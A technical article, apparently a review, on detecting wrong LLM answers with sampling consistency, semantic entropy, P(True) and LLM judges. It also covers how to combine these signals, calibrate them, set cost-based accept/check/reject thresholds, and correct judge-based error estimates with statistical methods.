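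For groundedness in RAG, Jury-on-Demand's scores had a Kendall's τ of 0.68 with human grades, compared with 0.65 for a fixed weighted average, 0.63 for the best single judge and 0.58 for a plain average of all ten judges. A plain average also did worse than the best judge in two of Kohli's datasets. Jury-on-Demand needs human grades to train its predictors, and the trained predictors carried over only partly to new subject areas.

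## Which signal works best on the same answers, and does combining them help?

Sampling consistency compares several answers from one model, whereas a panel of judges gives several opinions on one answer. Because sampling consistency needs only text, it is the main alternative to token probabilities and P(True) for models whose APIs return no logprobs.

A model that has learned a fact tends to repeat it, while a model that is guessing often gives a different answer each time. *SelfCheckGPT* (2023) applied this idea to general text by checking each sentence of a response against other responses to the same prompt. On 238 passages by GPT-3, mostly about people, it did better than the other methods tested. Its best version used a language model to compare the texts, which takes a lot of computing.

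### Grouping answers by meaning

The best-known score of this kind is semantic entropy, which Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, compute in three steps:

1. Sample ten answers to the question.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each entails the other, according to an NLI model or a general language model.
3. Compute the entropy over the groups:

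SE = −Σ_C P(C) log P(C)

where P(C) is the share of answers in group C. Another version weights the groups by token probabilities, but the text-only version performed about as well.

Suppose a model answers the question about Australia's capital ten times. Seven answers name Canberra in various wordings, two name Sydney and one names Melbourne. The entropy is −(0.7 log 0.7 + 0.2 log 0.2 + 0.1 log 0.1), or 0.80. Bouchard and Chauhan turn the entropy into a confidence score by dividing it by its maximum, log 10, and subtracting the result from 1, which gives 0.65. The score ranges from 0, when all ten answers differ, to 1, when they all match.

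This score describes the question, so it is 0.65 whether the user sees "Canberra" or "Melbourne". To rate a particular answer, a developer can compare it with the other nine. "Canberra" matches six of them and scores 0.67, while "Melbourne" matches none and scores 0. Entailment-based consistency makes the same comparison but averages the NLI model's entailment probabilities instead of counting matches.

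Grouping can go wrong when answers differ in detail. Farquhar and colleagues describe a model that dated the launch of a television service to "1 October 1998" in some answers and "1998" in others. The full date entails the year but not vice versa, so the method formed two groups and wrongly treated the model as uncertain.

Across 30 combinations of tasks and models, semantic entropy averaged an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.698 for P(True) and 0.691 for an entropy that ignores meaning. P(True) seemed to improve with model size, so its disadvantage may be smaller for today's models.

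### Errors that repeat in every sample

Consistency can't reveal an error that the model makes every time. Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect only arbitrary errors, and they warn that it doesn't help when a model has learned something false.

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) calls an error consistent if 15 sampled answers all have the same meaning as the model's most likely answer. The table gives the paper's AUROC for telling each kind of error, consistent or not, from right answers, averaged over four open models and two datasets.

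| Score | Errors that vary | Errors that repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| P(True) | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Token probabilities | 0.75 | 0.56 |

The result for semantic entropy is almost true by definition, because the researchers selected errors that didn't vary. The drop for P(True) is more informative, and it fits the earlier point that a model tends to rate its own consistent errors as true.

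Repeated errors are common enough to matter. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that for about 12% of Llama 3 8B's hallucinations on one question set, all ten sampled answers were identical. In Tan and colleagues' tests on science questions, larger models made fewer errors that varied, but the number of repeated errors stayed level or rose slightly, so repeated errors made up a larger share of the total.

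A second model may help detect errors that the first makes consistently. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen2.5 14B consistently got wrong. LLM judges often share a decision model's most confident errors, perhaps because they graded an answer they had been given, whereas Llama answered the questions independently.

### Four signals compared

Bouchard and Chauhan (2025) compared token probabilities, consistency and judges on 1,000 questions from each of six datasets. GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro answered each question once, then 15 more times for comparison. Each model also judged its own and the other's answers as correct, incorrect or uncertain. The judges were generally the weakest signal. On Gemini's answers to simple maths problems, the best judge had an AUROC of 0.51, compared with 0.88 for semantic entropy. These results are weak evidence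 about current judges, because both models are old and a judge with only three possible verdicts gives many answers the same score.

Chauhan and colleagues ran a broader comparison in August 2026, with four newer models and ten extra samples per prompt. The models wrote short answers, Python programs, and paragraphs about rivers and edible mushrooms. For programs, consistency is the share of samples that a language model judges to give the same output as the original for every valid input. For paragraphs, the researchers scored each claim by how strongly the sampled paragraphs entailed it. The table gives AUROC for some of the results.

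| Task and model | Sequence probability | P(True) | Stated confidence | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenR1-Math, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| OpenR1-Math, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| OpenR1-Math, GPT-4o | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| OpenR1-Math, GPT-4o-mini | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| SimpleQA, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.82 |
| SimpleQA, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.85 |
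| SimpleQA, GPT-4o | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| SimpleQA, GPT-4o-mini | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| Python, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Python, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.58 | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| Python, GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| Python, GPT-4o-mini | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| River facts, all four models | not tested | 0.56–0.65 | 0.54–0.57 | 0.66–0.67 |

Among these four signals, consistency was best in 21 of the study's 32 combinations of model and task, P(True) in six and sequence probability in four, with one tie. Stated confidence was never best.

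The ranking of the signals depends on both the model and the task. On OpenR1-Math, sequence probability worked best for GPT-4o and P(True) for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Sequence probability did little better than chance for Gemini 2.5 Pro on SimpleQA. Its ECE there was 0.46, which equals the model's error rate and is what a score stuck near 1 would get.

OpenHalDet is a useful check because it covers different models and more tasks. Li and colleagues sampled five extra answers per question. The table gives AUROC averaged over their four open models, and "consistency" means the version of SelfCheckGPT that uses an NLI model.

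| Task | Perplexity | P(True) | Consistency | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Maths | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| Code | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| RAG | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Summaries | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.53 |

Consistency no longer clearly leads, and semantic entropy does far worse than in Farquhar and colleagues' tests. Using five samples instead of ten may explain part of this, and the length of the answers probably matters too. The maths answers include written reasoning, and two correct solutions that take different steps may not entail each other, so semantic entropy could put them in separate groups. When a task has final answers, it is better to compare those. In both studies, stated confidence is usually the weaker choice.

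### Combining scores

The signals fail for different reasons, so a combination could do better than any of them. The simplest way to combine two scores is to multiply them. Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *CoCoA*, compute

u = u_token × (1/M) Σ_i (1 − g_i)

where u_token is an uncertainty measure based on token probabilities, such as perplexity, and g_i is the similarity between the answer and the i-th of M samples. They tested three token measures on three kinds of task with three models that had no instruction tuning. In 26 of the 27 comparisons, the product did better than the token measure alone. For Llama 3.1 8B's translations, it raised the prediction-rejection ratio from 0.56 to 0.62.

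With this formula, an answer that matches every sample gets an uncertainty of 0, whatever its token probabilities, so an error repeated in every sample is never flagged. Chauhan and colleagues instead multiply two confidence scores, the geometric mean of the token probabilities and the average similarity. An answer with a geometric mean of 0.5 that matches every sample scores 0.5, so a low value for either score lowers the result. This version was the best single score in a few cases, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro on the multi-step questions in HotpotQA, where its AUROC was 0.81.

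With labeled answers, a developer can learn how much weight each score deserves. Logistic regression, for example, computes

confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + Σ_k w_k s_k)))

where s_k are the individual scores and b and the weights w_k are fitted to the labels. Chauhan and colleagues compared this with a weighted average and two methods that combine many decision trees. The best of the four methods beat the best single score in 30 of 32 combinations of model and task.

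The researchers note that choosing the best single score by its test results gives it an unfair advantage, but the best combining method has the same advantage. A fairer test uses only logistic regression, the combining method the paper recommends. By the paper's rounded figures, it was ahead of the best single score in 25 combinations, level in five and behind in two. This supports combining scores, though in the 20 short-answer combinations even the best method added only about 0.03 to AUROC on average. *BEACON* (2026) reports a much larger gain, from 0.60 for semantic entropy alone to 0.82 for 31 features together, but the 0.82 comes from its best run.

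The 30 wins used the full training sets, which had about 700 labeled answers for each short-answer task. The simpler methods usually leveled off at 100 to 200 labels, so a developer can get most of the benefit with that many. But Bouchard and Chauhan (2025) found that logistic regression did worse than most of the single scores it combined. They used a weighted average instead, which had a higher AUROC than the best single score in 18 of 24 cases in a later version of the study with four models. It is worth holding back some labels to check that a combination helps.

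Calibration improved more than ranking. In the 2026 study, the best combination's ECE was never above 0.06. But this improvement comes mainly from fitting the scores to labels. For Gemini 2.5 Flash on SimpleQA, logistic regression had an ECE of 0.08, while the weighted average, tuned only for ranking, had an ECE of 0.42. Rescaling one good score with the same labels might give much of the benefit.

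The next table shows how the gain depends on API access, with AUROC averaged over the 20 short-answer combinations.

| Available signals | Best single score | Best combination |
|---|---|---|
| Logprobs of one answer | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Text only, with extra samples | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| All signals | 0.79 | 0.82 |

Combining several summaries of the same logprobs adds little because they contain much the same information. On average, combinations of text-only signals, which don't need logprobs, only match the best single score from the full set, so Chauhan and colleagues seem too generous in describing them as nearly as effective as full combinations. Removing the signals that need logprobs hurt most for Gemini 2.5 Flash on OpenR1-Math, where AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.79. P(True) was the best single score there, and a caller without logprobs could partly replace it by sampling True or False verdicts.

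Combinations trained on one dataset also worked on another of the same kind, such as a second set of maths problems. They beat the best single score in 23 of 28 cases, tied in two and lost in three. Their AUROC was never more than 0.03 below that of a combination trained on answers drawn from the same dataset as the test answers. The researchers did not test transfer between models or between different kinds of task.

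Calibration may transfer less well than ranking. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 93% of its HotpotQA answers right but only 31% of its SimpleQA answers. A combination of signals trained on HotpotQA could rank SimpleQA answers correctly and still give them scores that are far too high.

### What each signal costs

The table shows the extra work per answer in Chauhan and colleagues' setup, with ten samples. A combination takes as much work as all its parts together.

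| Signal | Extra calls to the same model | Calls to another model | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| P(True) or stated confidence | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Consistency of short answers or code | 10 | 0 | 10–55 |
| Consistency of claims in long answers | 10 | 21 | 10 per distinct claim |

Comparing one answer with ten samples takes ten comparisons, while comparing all 11 with one another takes 55. Long answers need many more. The paragraphs averaged about 32 claims, so checking only the original paragraph's claims against the ten samples would take about 320 comparisons.

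*Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) estimates semantic entropy with a Bayesian method that needs 41% fewer samples on average for the same performance. More sampling won't help if the samples hardly vary, which Bouchard and Chauhan identify as a weakness of consistency scores. Some current APIs make this harder to fix by not letting callers raise the temperature.

### When the labels share a bias with the score

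These comparisons depend on knowing which answers are right. Researchers usually grade free-form answers with software, and grading mistakes can bias the comparison toward one score.

A common labeling method, ROUGE-L, measures the longest sequence of words that an answer shares with a reference answer. Suppose the reference is "Canberra" and answers that score above 0.3 are labeled correct. "Canberra" scores 1, but "The capital of Australia is Canberra" scores only 0.29 and is labeled incorrect, because just one of its six words matches. Sequence probability also tends to be lower for long answers, so a low probability for this correct answer would count as detecting an error.

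*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) proves that such a shared bias distorts AUROC in a consistent direction. Labeling errors unrelated to the score only add noise and pull results toward 0.5. In the paper's experiments, answer length alone looked competitive as a confidence score when the labels came from word overlap or text similarity. It ranked last when the labels came from LLM judges, whose labels were among the closest to human judgments.

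The method used to label answers as correct can reverse the ranking of two signals. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compared perplexity and semantic entropy on Mistral 7B's answers to one question set. With ROUGE-L labels, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.85 and semantic entropy 0.84. When GPT-4o-mini supplied the labels instead, perplexity fell to 0.58 and semantic entropy to 0.73. The paper gives perplexity's fall as 45.9%, which is relative to the lower figure, but it is 31% relative to the original 0.85.

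LLM judges that label answers can share a different bias with the confidence scores. Santilli and colleagues warn against using the same model to label answers and to compute a confidence score. In Chauhan and colleagues' study, Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the short answers, including its own, and its P(True) was one of the scores. This overlap probably had little effect, because the grader had reference answers and agreed with two human annotators on 98.8% and 96.2% of 400 answers. Flash's P(True) also did well on code, where the labels came from running the programs.

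*MCQA-Eval* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) avoids labeling software by using multiple-choice questions. It removes the options from the prompt, scores each option as if the model had written it as a free-form answer, and takes the labels from the test's answer key. The method is meant to complement the usual tests, since a test's options may differ from the errors a model makes by itself. It also can't test semantic entropy, which gives every answer to a question the same score.

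## How should a score decide whether to accept, reject or escalate an answer?

Suppose a wrong answer from a shop's chatbot costs the shop $50 on average, and having a person check an answer costs $5. The shop needs only these two figures and a confidence score to decide which answers to release and which to check.

### Setting the threshold from costs

If an answer has probability p of being right, releasing it costs (1 − p) × L on average, where L is the cost of a wrong answer. Checking it costs c, assuming that the reviewer catches every error. Releasing is no more expensive than checking when (1 − p) × L ≤ c, which rearranges to

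p ≥ 1 − c/L

*JEV-as-a-Judge* credits cost-based thresholds to Chow (1970) and Elkan (2001). If a wrong answer costs $50 (L) and a check costs $5 (c), the threshold is 1 − 5/50, or 0.9. If reviewers catch only 80% of errors, a check saves an average of $40 per wrong answer instead of $50, and the threshold falls to 1 − 5/40, or 0.875.

The shop can also reject an answer without checking it and have the chatbot reply that it can't help. Suppose this costs $20 if the answer was right and nothing if it was wrong. Rejecting then costs $20 × p on average, which is less than the $5 cost of a check when p is below 0.25. The shop should release answers when p is 0.9 or above, check them when p is from 0.25 to 0.9, and reject the rest.

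Often only the ratio of the costs matters, and even that is hard to know. In the legal test where a model picks the holding a court cited or "none of these", Demir computed the cost of a policy as

k × wrong citations + unnecessary reviews

Gemini 3.8 Flash alone gave a wrong citation on 18.4% of items and sent 3.0% to a person unnecessarily. Accepting its answer only when Perplexity's decision model agreed lowered wrong citations to 9.4% but raised unnecessary reviews to 12.7%. The agreement rule is better if k, the number of times worse a wrong citation is than an unnecessary review, is above about 1.1. At k = 10, the best policy for most pairs of models sent more than half of the items to a person. Demir knows of no measured value of k for legal research. The formula also makes cautious policies look better than they are, because it leaves out the time lawyers spend reviewing items that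 had no correct holding.

### Turning a score into a probability

The threshold is correct only if p is a calibrated probability. If answers that score 0.9 are right 75% of the time, releasing one costs $12.50 on average, more than twice the cost of checking it. Three standard methods use labeled answers to correct the scores.

Temperature scaling divides the log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), by a single number T. The developer picks the T that gives the lowest cross-entropy on the labeled answers.

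Platt scaling, the two-number formula given earlier, also adds a constant to the log-odds, so it can correct a judge that is too strict or too lenient.

Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score never means a lower probability. It goes through the labeled answers in order of score and averages neighboring groups wherever the higher-scoring group was right less often. Suppose the shop has 20 labeled answers at each of five scores:

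| Raw score | Right among 20 answers | After isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.70 | 70% | 65% |
| 0.80 | 60% | 65% |
| 0.90 | 85% | 85% |
| 0.99 | 95% | 95% |

With a threshold of 0.9, the shop should now release only the answers that score 0.99. But two more errors among those 20 answers would have put them below the threshold too. Isotonic regression needs more labels than the other two methods because it estimates each step from the few answers near it.

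Recalibration can make scores worse. *JEV-as-a-Judge* fitted a temperature to Jev's probabilities on each of three benchmarks and measured cross-entropy (lower is better) on new items. Cross-entropy fell from 0.496 to 0.304 on answers checked against evidence, but rose from 0.192 to 0.216 on RewardBench, a set of preference pairs, and from 0.449 to 0.475 on JudgeBench. The RewardBench fit used only 64 labeled pairs, and the JudgeBench fit used 32. Developers should therefore test any correction on labels not used to fit it.

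### Why most flags can be false alarms

In the tests of source conflicts described earlier, GPT-6 Sol missed 5.9% of faulty responses and wrongly flagged 28.8% of sound ones, while Perplexity's decision model missed 31.5% and wrongly flagged 3.2%. About 35% of the test responses were faulty. Suppose only 5% of the shop's answers are ungrounded, or 50 in every 1,000, and the shop checks every flagged answer. The costs in the table use unrounded counts.

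| Per 1,000 answers | GPT-6 Sol | Perplexity's model |
|---|---|---|
| Ungrounded answers flagged | 47 | 34 |
| Grounded answers flagged | 274 | 30 |
| Share of flags that are right | 15% | 53% |
| Ungrounded answers missed | 3 | 16 |
| Cost of checks, at $5 each | $1,603 | $323 |
| Cost of misses, at $50 each | $148 | $788 |
| Total cost | $1,751 | $1,111 |

Releasing everything unchecked would cost $2,500 and checking everything would cost $5,000, so either judge saves money. Perplexity's model is cheaper if a wrong answer costs less than $100. Above that, GPT-6 Sol's lower miss rate makes up for its false alarms.

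A check costs a tenth as much as a wrong answer (c/L = 0.1), so it is worth its cost only if the answer has at least a 10% chance of being wrong. If the share of ungrounded answers fell to 3%, only 9% of the answers GPT-6 Sol flags would be ungrounded, so the shop would save money by ignoring the flags.

### Recovering the true error rate

GPT-6 Sol flags 32% of the shop's answers when only 5% are ungrounded, so its flag rate is a poor estimate of the error rate. The Rogan–Gladen correction, published in 1978 for medical screening tests, works backward from the flag rate:

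e = (f − a) / (s − a)

Here e is the true error rate, f is the flag rate, a is the share of grounded answers the judge flags, and s is the share of ungrounded answers it flags. The developer estimates a and s from human labels. For GPT-6 Sol, e = (0.321 − 0.288) / (0.941 − 0.288) ≈ 0.05.

The result is very sensitive to a. If GPT-6 Sol actually wrongly flagged 25% of the shop's grounded answers, its flag rate would be 28.5%, and the formula, still using 28.8% for a, would give an impossible error rate of −0.5%. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets such negative estimates to zero. It applied the correction to a judge of whether pairs of reviewers' comments were similar, using a false-alarm rate of 3.2% to correct verdicts on 65,704 pairs. That rate came from only 3 errors in 94 labeled pairs, but the paper's confidence intervals account for this uncertainty.

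*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives a confidence interval that covers uncertainty in both the flag rate and the judge's error rates. Its variance formula implies that a judge may add little to human labels. With 200 randomly chosen human labels and unlimited grades from GPT-6 Sol, the corrected estimate of the shop's error rate has a standard error of about 4.8 percentage points. Counting the ungrounded answers among the same 200, without using the judge, gives 1.5 points. Lee and colleagues found that none of seven judges beat human labels alone on Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between two models' answers, but GPT-4.1 mini did on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

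Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced a method that combines many machine predictions with a few human labels. ARES, described earlier, uses it to correct its judges. The method measures how far off the judge is on the labeled answers and subtracts this from its overall flag rate:

estimate = judge's rate on all answers − (judge's rate − human rate, on the labeled answers)

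Suppose the judge, GPT-6 Sol, flags 32% of all answers as ungrounded. In the labeled sample it flags 33%, while people find 6% ungrounded. The estimated share of ungrounded answers is then 32 − (33 − 6), or 5%. The confidence interval is valid even if the judge is poor, as long as the labeled answers are a random sample.

A poor judge still adds noise, so *PPI++* (2023) gives its grades an adjustable weight λ:

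estimate = human rate + λ × (judge's rate on all answers − judge's rate on the labeled answers)

Setting λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. If the shop has 10,000 answers and labels 200, the best λ is about 0.14 for GPT-6 Sol and 0.50 for Perplexity's model.

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives a formula for how many human labels such a combination is worth:

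n_eff = n / (1 − ρ² × (1 − n/N))

where n is the number of labeled answers, N is the total and ρ is the correlation between the judge's grades and the human ones. For the shop, ρ² is 0.09 for GPT-6 Sol and 0.33 for Perplexity's model, so the 200 labels become worth 220 and 298. Thousands of grades from GPT-6 Sol add as much information as 20 human labels. Arawjo recommends aiming for a ρ² of at least 0.4 and not using a judge below 0.2.

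Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compared the methods on people's choices between Claude Opus 4 and three other models. For each comparison, they used the human labels for 10% of the 414 to 494 pairs. The 90% confidence interval for Claude's win rate had an average width of 0.76 to 0.96 with Rogan–Gladen, nearly the whole range from 0 to 1. The average width was 0.35 to 0.44 with the original prediction-powered method and 0.27 to 0.30 with PPI++. But the 41 to 49 human labels alone would give widths of about 0.23 to 0.26 by the usual formula, so these judges probably contributed little or nothing.

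Using the raw grades would be worse. In some of Chen and colleagues' comparisons, the interval computed from them never contained the true win rate. High agreement with people doesn't solve this problem. In one of Arawjo's simulations, two systems were equally good and the judge had a kappa of 0.81, but its raw grades showed a statistically significant difference about 37% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. If a judge is slightly more lenient toward one system, it repeats that error across thousands of grades, and the error looks like a real difference. Arawjo advises labeling at least 30 randomly chosen answers per system and tuning the judge's prompt on other answers.

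### Guarantees and what they assume

Conformal methods use labeled answers to choose a threshold with a mathematical guarantee. One version limits the share of all answers that the system both accepts and gets wrong. With n labeled answers and a limit of α, the developer picks the lowest threshold for which

(labeled answers accepted and wrong + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

With 499 labeled answers and a limit of 5%, this allows at most 24 wrong answers to be accepted. On average over random draws of the labeled set, the system will then accept a wrong answer in at most 5% of future cases. This holds even if the score is poor, as long as the labeled and future answers come from the same distribution. But a system that accepts only one answer in five could meet the limit even if a quarter of its accepted answers were wrong.

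Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, instead limit the error rate among the accepted verdicts of a judge that compares two answers. An error here means disagreeing with the majority of human annotators. The threshold comes from a sequence of tests:

1. Start with a very strict threshold, such as 0.999, and count the judge's errors among the labeled pairs that pass it.
2. Compute an upper confidence bound on the true error rate, which allows for bad luck in the sample.
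3. If the bound is within the limit, lower the threshold and test again. Stop at the first failure and keep the last threshold that passed.

Suppose the limit is 10% and the developer wants 90% confidence. At a threshold of 0.95, 6 of 120 verdicts are wrong, and the upper bound on the error rate is about 9%, so the threshold passes. At 0.90, 15 of 200 (7.5%) are wrong, but the upper bound is about 10.5%, so that threshold fails and the developer keeps 0.95.

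Jung and colleagues tested the full method, a cascade of three judges, on pairs of summaries. Mistral 7B judges each pair first. If its confidence is too low, the pair goes to GPT-3.5, and then to GPT-4 Turbo if it is still unresolved. If GPT-4 Turbo's confidence is also too low, the method gives no verdict. The test used 500 labels, a target of 90% agreement and 1,000 random splits of the data.

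| Method | Pairs with a verdict | Splits that met the target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo on every pair | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, confidence of at least 0.9 | 89.6% | 42.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, threshold based on observed errors | 57.7% | 47.5% |
| Trust or Escalate | 55.7% | 90.8% |

The success rate matches the chosen confidence of 90%, but people would still have to judge the remaining 44% of pairs.

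To measure confidence, Jung and colleagues prompted each judge several times with examples of different annotators' choices and averaged its probabilities. With five such prompts per pair, the cascade cost 2.8 times as much as asking GPT-4 Turbo once on Chatbot Arena data. With one prompt, it cost 0.66 times as much as the single GPT-4 Turbo query and still gave verdicts on 60.9% of pairs, compared with 63.2% with five prompts.

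A guaranteed average accuracy can conflict with the shop's cost rule. Suppose 100 answers each have a 99% chance of being right and another 50 each have a 75% chance. Together they average 91%, so a system with a 90% target could accept all 150. But releasing one of the weaker 50 costs $12.50 on average, which is more than the $5 it costs to check it.

### Accepting confident verdicts and escalating the rest

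*JEV-as-a-Judge* tests a simpler cascade with no formal guarantee. Jev compares two answers in both orders, and the software averages the probabilities from the two comparisons. If the higher average reaches a threshold, the software accepts Jev's verdict. Otherwise, GPT-6 Astra judges the pair without seeing that verdict.

The researchers chose a threshold of 0.9 from 96 labeled pairs for the first two rows of the table. The last two rows come from a live test on new sets of pairs, where 100 labels per set led to stricter thresholds of 0.95 and 0.99. PPE contains right and wrong answers to exam, maths, coding and formatting tasks.

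| Pairs | Jev alone | GPT-6 Astra alone | Cascade | Escalated | Cost relative to GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 92.8% | 92.4% | 93.7% | 25% | 27% |
| JudgeBench | 81.3% | 93.0% | 92.2% | 65% | 67% |
| PPE | 78.2% | 88.2% | 88.2% | 68% | 69% |
| JudgeBench, answers by Claude | 70.9% | 94.7% | 94.7% | 89% | 91% |

On RewardBench, the cascade beat both judges because the two made errors on different pairs. Where Jev was weak, the cascade stayed accurate by escalating most pairs, so it saved little.

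Escalating to another model saves less than checking with a reliable person, because pairs that are hard for one judge tend to be hard for the other. It pays when

(p₂ − p) × L > c₂

where p₂ is the second judge's probability of being right and c₂ is its fee. Across the paper's main benchmarks, Jev was right on 67.7% of the items where its confidence was below 0.9, and GPT-6 Astra was right on 75.0%. At about 1.2 cents per judgment, escalating these items is worthwhile if a wrong verdict costs more than about 17 cents.

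Small samples make it easy to choose too low a threshold. The researchers allowed the cascade to be at most two percentage points less accurate than GPT-6 Astra. When they simulated choosing the threshold by the observed loss, the true loss exceeded two points in 40% to 50% of draws. Their better rule uses a confidence bound:

d − 1.645 × s / √n ≥ −0.02

Here d is the cascade's accuracy minus GPT-6 Astra's on n labeled items, and s is the standard deviation of the per-item differences. With 96 labels, this rule cut the failure rate to about 5%.

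A cascade depends on the first judge being unsure when it is wrong. Among Jev's verdicts with a confidence of at least 0.9, 7.9% were wrong when the wrong answer was written more elaborately, compared with 1.5% when the right answer was. On pairs that tested formatting instructions, the AUROC of Jev's confidence was only 0.57.

Jev failed most clearly at detecting hallucinations in general prose without a reference text. It matched 53.5% of the human labels at an average confidence of 0.91, and its AUROC was 0.498, so no threshold could have helped. Escalating to GPT-5.4 would not have helped much either, since it matched only 56.0% of the labels.

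### When the questions or the model change

A threshold that works on one set of questions may be wrong for another. The Jev cascade stayed within half a point of GPT-6 Astra without escalating anything on RewardBench, but to do the same elsewhere it had to escalate 11% of answers on the evidence-checking benchmark and 90% of pairs on JudgeBench.

A judge's average error depends on the base rate, so an old estimate of it can give the wrong correction. Suppose the shop rewrites its policy and the share of ungrounded answers rises from 5% to 20%. GPT-6 Sol's flag rate rises to 41.9%. If the shop still subtracts the old average error of 27.1 points, as in prediction-powered inference, it estimates that 14.8% of answers are ungrounded. Rogan–Gladen gives the correct 20%, because it corrects the flag rate using only the judge's error rates on grounded and ungrounded answers. Lee and colleagues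 recommend it for this reason, despite its wider intervals.

Those error rates can also change when a different model writes the answers. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had Mistral Large grade biology answers from two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the raw grades put Qwen ahead by 12.7 points. A Rogan–Gladen correction with one shared set of labels increased Qwen's apparent lead to 33.0 points, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49.

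The judge was much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma than for Qwen. The difference s − a was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen, so one pair of error rates could not describe the judge on both models. PPI++ with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead but greatly overstated its lead, at 14.9 points. Fiedler recommends measuring s − a separately for each model before trusting any comparison.

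Thresholds transferred better in Trust or Escalate, where Jung and colleagues set them on answers from one group of models and tested them on answers from others. The cascade still met its target in more than 90% of runs, though it gave slightly fewer verdicts. All the answers came from Chatbot Arena, so the test did not cover a change in the kind of question.

Replacing the judge takes less work than replacing the model that writes the answers. The developer can run the new judge on the existing labeled answers and recompute its error rates and threshold, whereas a new answering model produces new answers that people have to label.

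The labels also have to include answers that the system accepted. If the shop's staff check only low-scoring answers, they won't notice if errors increase among high-scoring ones. Checking 200 randomly chosen released answers each month would cost $1,000. If the error rate among released answers rose from 2% to 8%, staff would find about 16 errors a month instead of 4.
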